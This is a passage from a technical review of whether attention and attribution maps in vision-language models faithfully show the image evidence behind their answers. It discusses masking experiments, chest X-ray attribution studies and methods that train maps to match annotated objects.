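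Masking the 30% of patches with the most attention nevertheless lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points for LLaVA and 11.3 for PaliGemma. In a related paper, *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models* (2026), Mann, Saravanan and colleagues call attention "causally necessary, not informationally sufficient". They also trained a classifier on attention from all 32 layers of LLaVA. It predicted whether answers were correct with an AUC of 0.725, so attention carries some information about correctness that the simple measures miss.

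When Schaumlöffel and colleagues replaced a random 32% of LLaVA's image tokens, the share of objects it named fell from 58.1% to 55.4%. The task was different, but the small drop suggests that masking the most-attended 30% of an image does more harm than masking a random 30%.

The near-zero correlations are weak evidence about localisation or faithfulness, because a compact cluster gets the same score whether it falls on the bird or the water, and a faithful map can accompany a wrong answer. The study shows only that a compact attention map is a poor reason to trust the answer.

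Other work examines what models attend to in the image. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that deeper layers often attend to the relevant evidence even when the answer is wrong. *Same Attention, Different Truths* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that hallucinated objects receive as much attention as real ones in a model's middle and late layers.

The faithfulness of attention also differs from one input to the next, according to *Visual Attention Faithfulness in Vision-Language Models Is Heterogeneous* (2026), by Xurui Song, Weishi Wang and colleagues. *AnswerMap* summarises their findings as showing that often no attended region is necessary on its own. This could happen when an image contains redundant cues, such as a shop's name on both the sign and the window. An average over many images would not distinguish these cases from those in which attention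 is wrong.

### Images in which the object matters

Schaumlöffel and colleagues also compared the object's tokens with those that an attribution method ranked highest. They replaced about 8% of LLaVA's image tokens with an average token, which removes their content:

| Tokens replaced | Objects named | Box score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1% | 35.3% |
| Random | 56.6% | 35.1% |
| Highest by integrated gradients | 44.0% | 15.8% |
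| On the object | 19.4% | 5.9% |

Integrated gradients adds up the gradients of the output as the input changes from a blank baseline to the actual image. The tokens it ranked highest mattered more than random ones, but much less than those on the object. In this experiment, the annotation showed what the model used better than integrated gradients did.

The researchers chose images that made this likely, keeping only objects that the models named in the original photograph but not after the object was painted out. The result therefore doesn't show how often models rely on the object in ordinary photographs.

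Shuffling all the image tokens reduced LLaVA's box score to 1.9%, while the share of objects it named rose slightly, to 62.4%. LLaVA can evidently name an object without being able to locate it. A map can show which patches contributed to the name, but the positions of those patches may not have mattered.

Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, used edited images to choose cases for testing maps. They asked models whether an X-ray showed a particular finding, such as an enlarged heart, and kept a case only if it passed three checks:

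1. The model answered correctly.
2. The answer changed when an image editor removed the finding from the area that experts had marked.
3. The answer stayed the same when the editor changed the rest of the image.

In cases that pass, the marked area is a target that the model is known to depend on. Only 2.3% of cases passed for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 4.9% for Lingshu-7B, a medical model based on it. For nearly all the others, the study gives no reason to treat the experts' box as the evidence that the model used.

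Across six models, none of the 11 existing methods found the marked areas reliably. On the ImaGenome X-rays, the best of them had an IoU of 39.2%, but its boxes covered 99.9% of the marked area, and only 39.3% of the area inside them was marked. Drawing a box around the whole image every time would give almost the same numbers.

The researchers' own method, MedFocus, reached 54.3%. It blacks out one anatomical region at a time, such as the left lung, and picks the region whose removal most lowers the probability of the answer. MedFocus may have an advantage because the cases were also selected by changing regions of the image. IoU can also be too strict here, since a faithful map may mark only the decisive part of the box.

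How much a model depends on a region also varies with the finding. *CheXthought* (2026) masked parts of chest X-rays and measured how often models still reported the finding. For Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, the rate was 0% for an enlarged heart and 75% for fluid around the lungs. A map that highlights the correct area may therefore be faithful when the model reports an enlarged heart but misleading when it reports fluid around the lungs.

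### Training the map to match the object

Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2026), in *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models*, train the model so that its token-activation maps coincide with annotated boxes. Let $p_i$ be the probability of the word "cat" at image token $i$, $G$ the tokens inside the cat's box and $\bar G$ those outside it. Their Logit Lens Loss is

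$$-\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{i\in G}\log p_i-\frac{1}{|\bar G|}\sum_{i\in\bar G}\log(1-p_i)$$

They add this loss, with a weight of 0.5, to the usual loss for predicting the next word. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and for a control that had the same further training without the new loss.

| Test | Original | Control | With Logit Lens Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map overlap with described objects, RefCOCOg | 53.2% | 54.5% | 65.9% |
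| Yes/no questions about objects, POPE | 86.8% | 90.5% | 93.9% |
| General questions, GQA | 60.4% | 60.5% | 60.7% |

Esmaeilkhani and Latecki call the new maps more faithful. But the loss applies to the final image tokens, so in principle training could perfect the maps by changing only those tokens, without affecting any answer.

In practice, the training also changed earlier layers, and the improvement on POPE shows that it affected the answers. The model may now rely more on the named objects, but the main experiments don't test this by hiding those objects before and after training.

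Training can also improve the agreement between a model's text and its attention. Berger, Chechik and Dalal (2026), in *Look Where You Say You're Looking*, trained models to attend to the objects they mention while reasoning. The models adjusted mostly by changing their text, writing shorter steps that referred to larger regions, which are easier for attention to match. With the text held constant, attention to the mentioned regions still increased, so the training had changed the attention as well.
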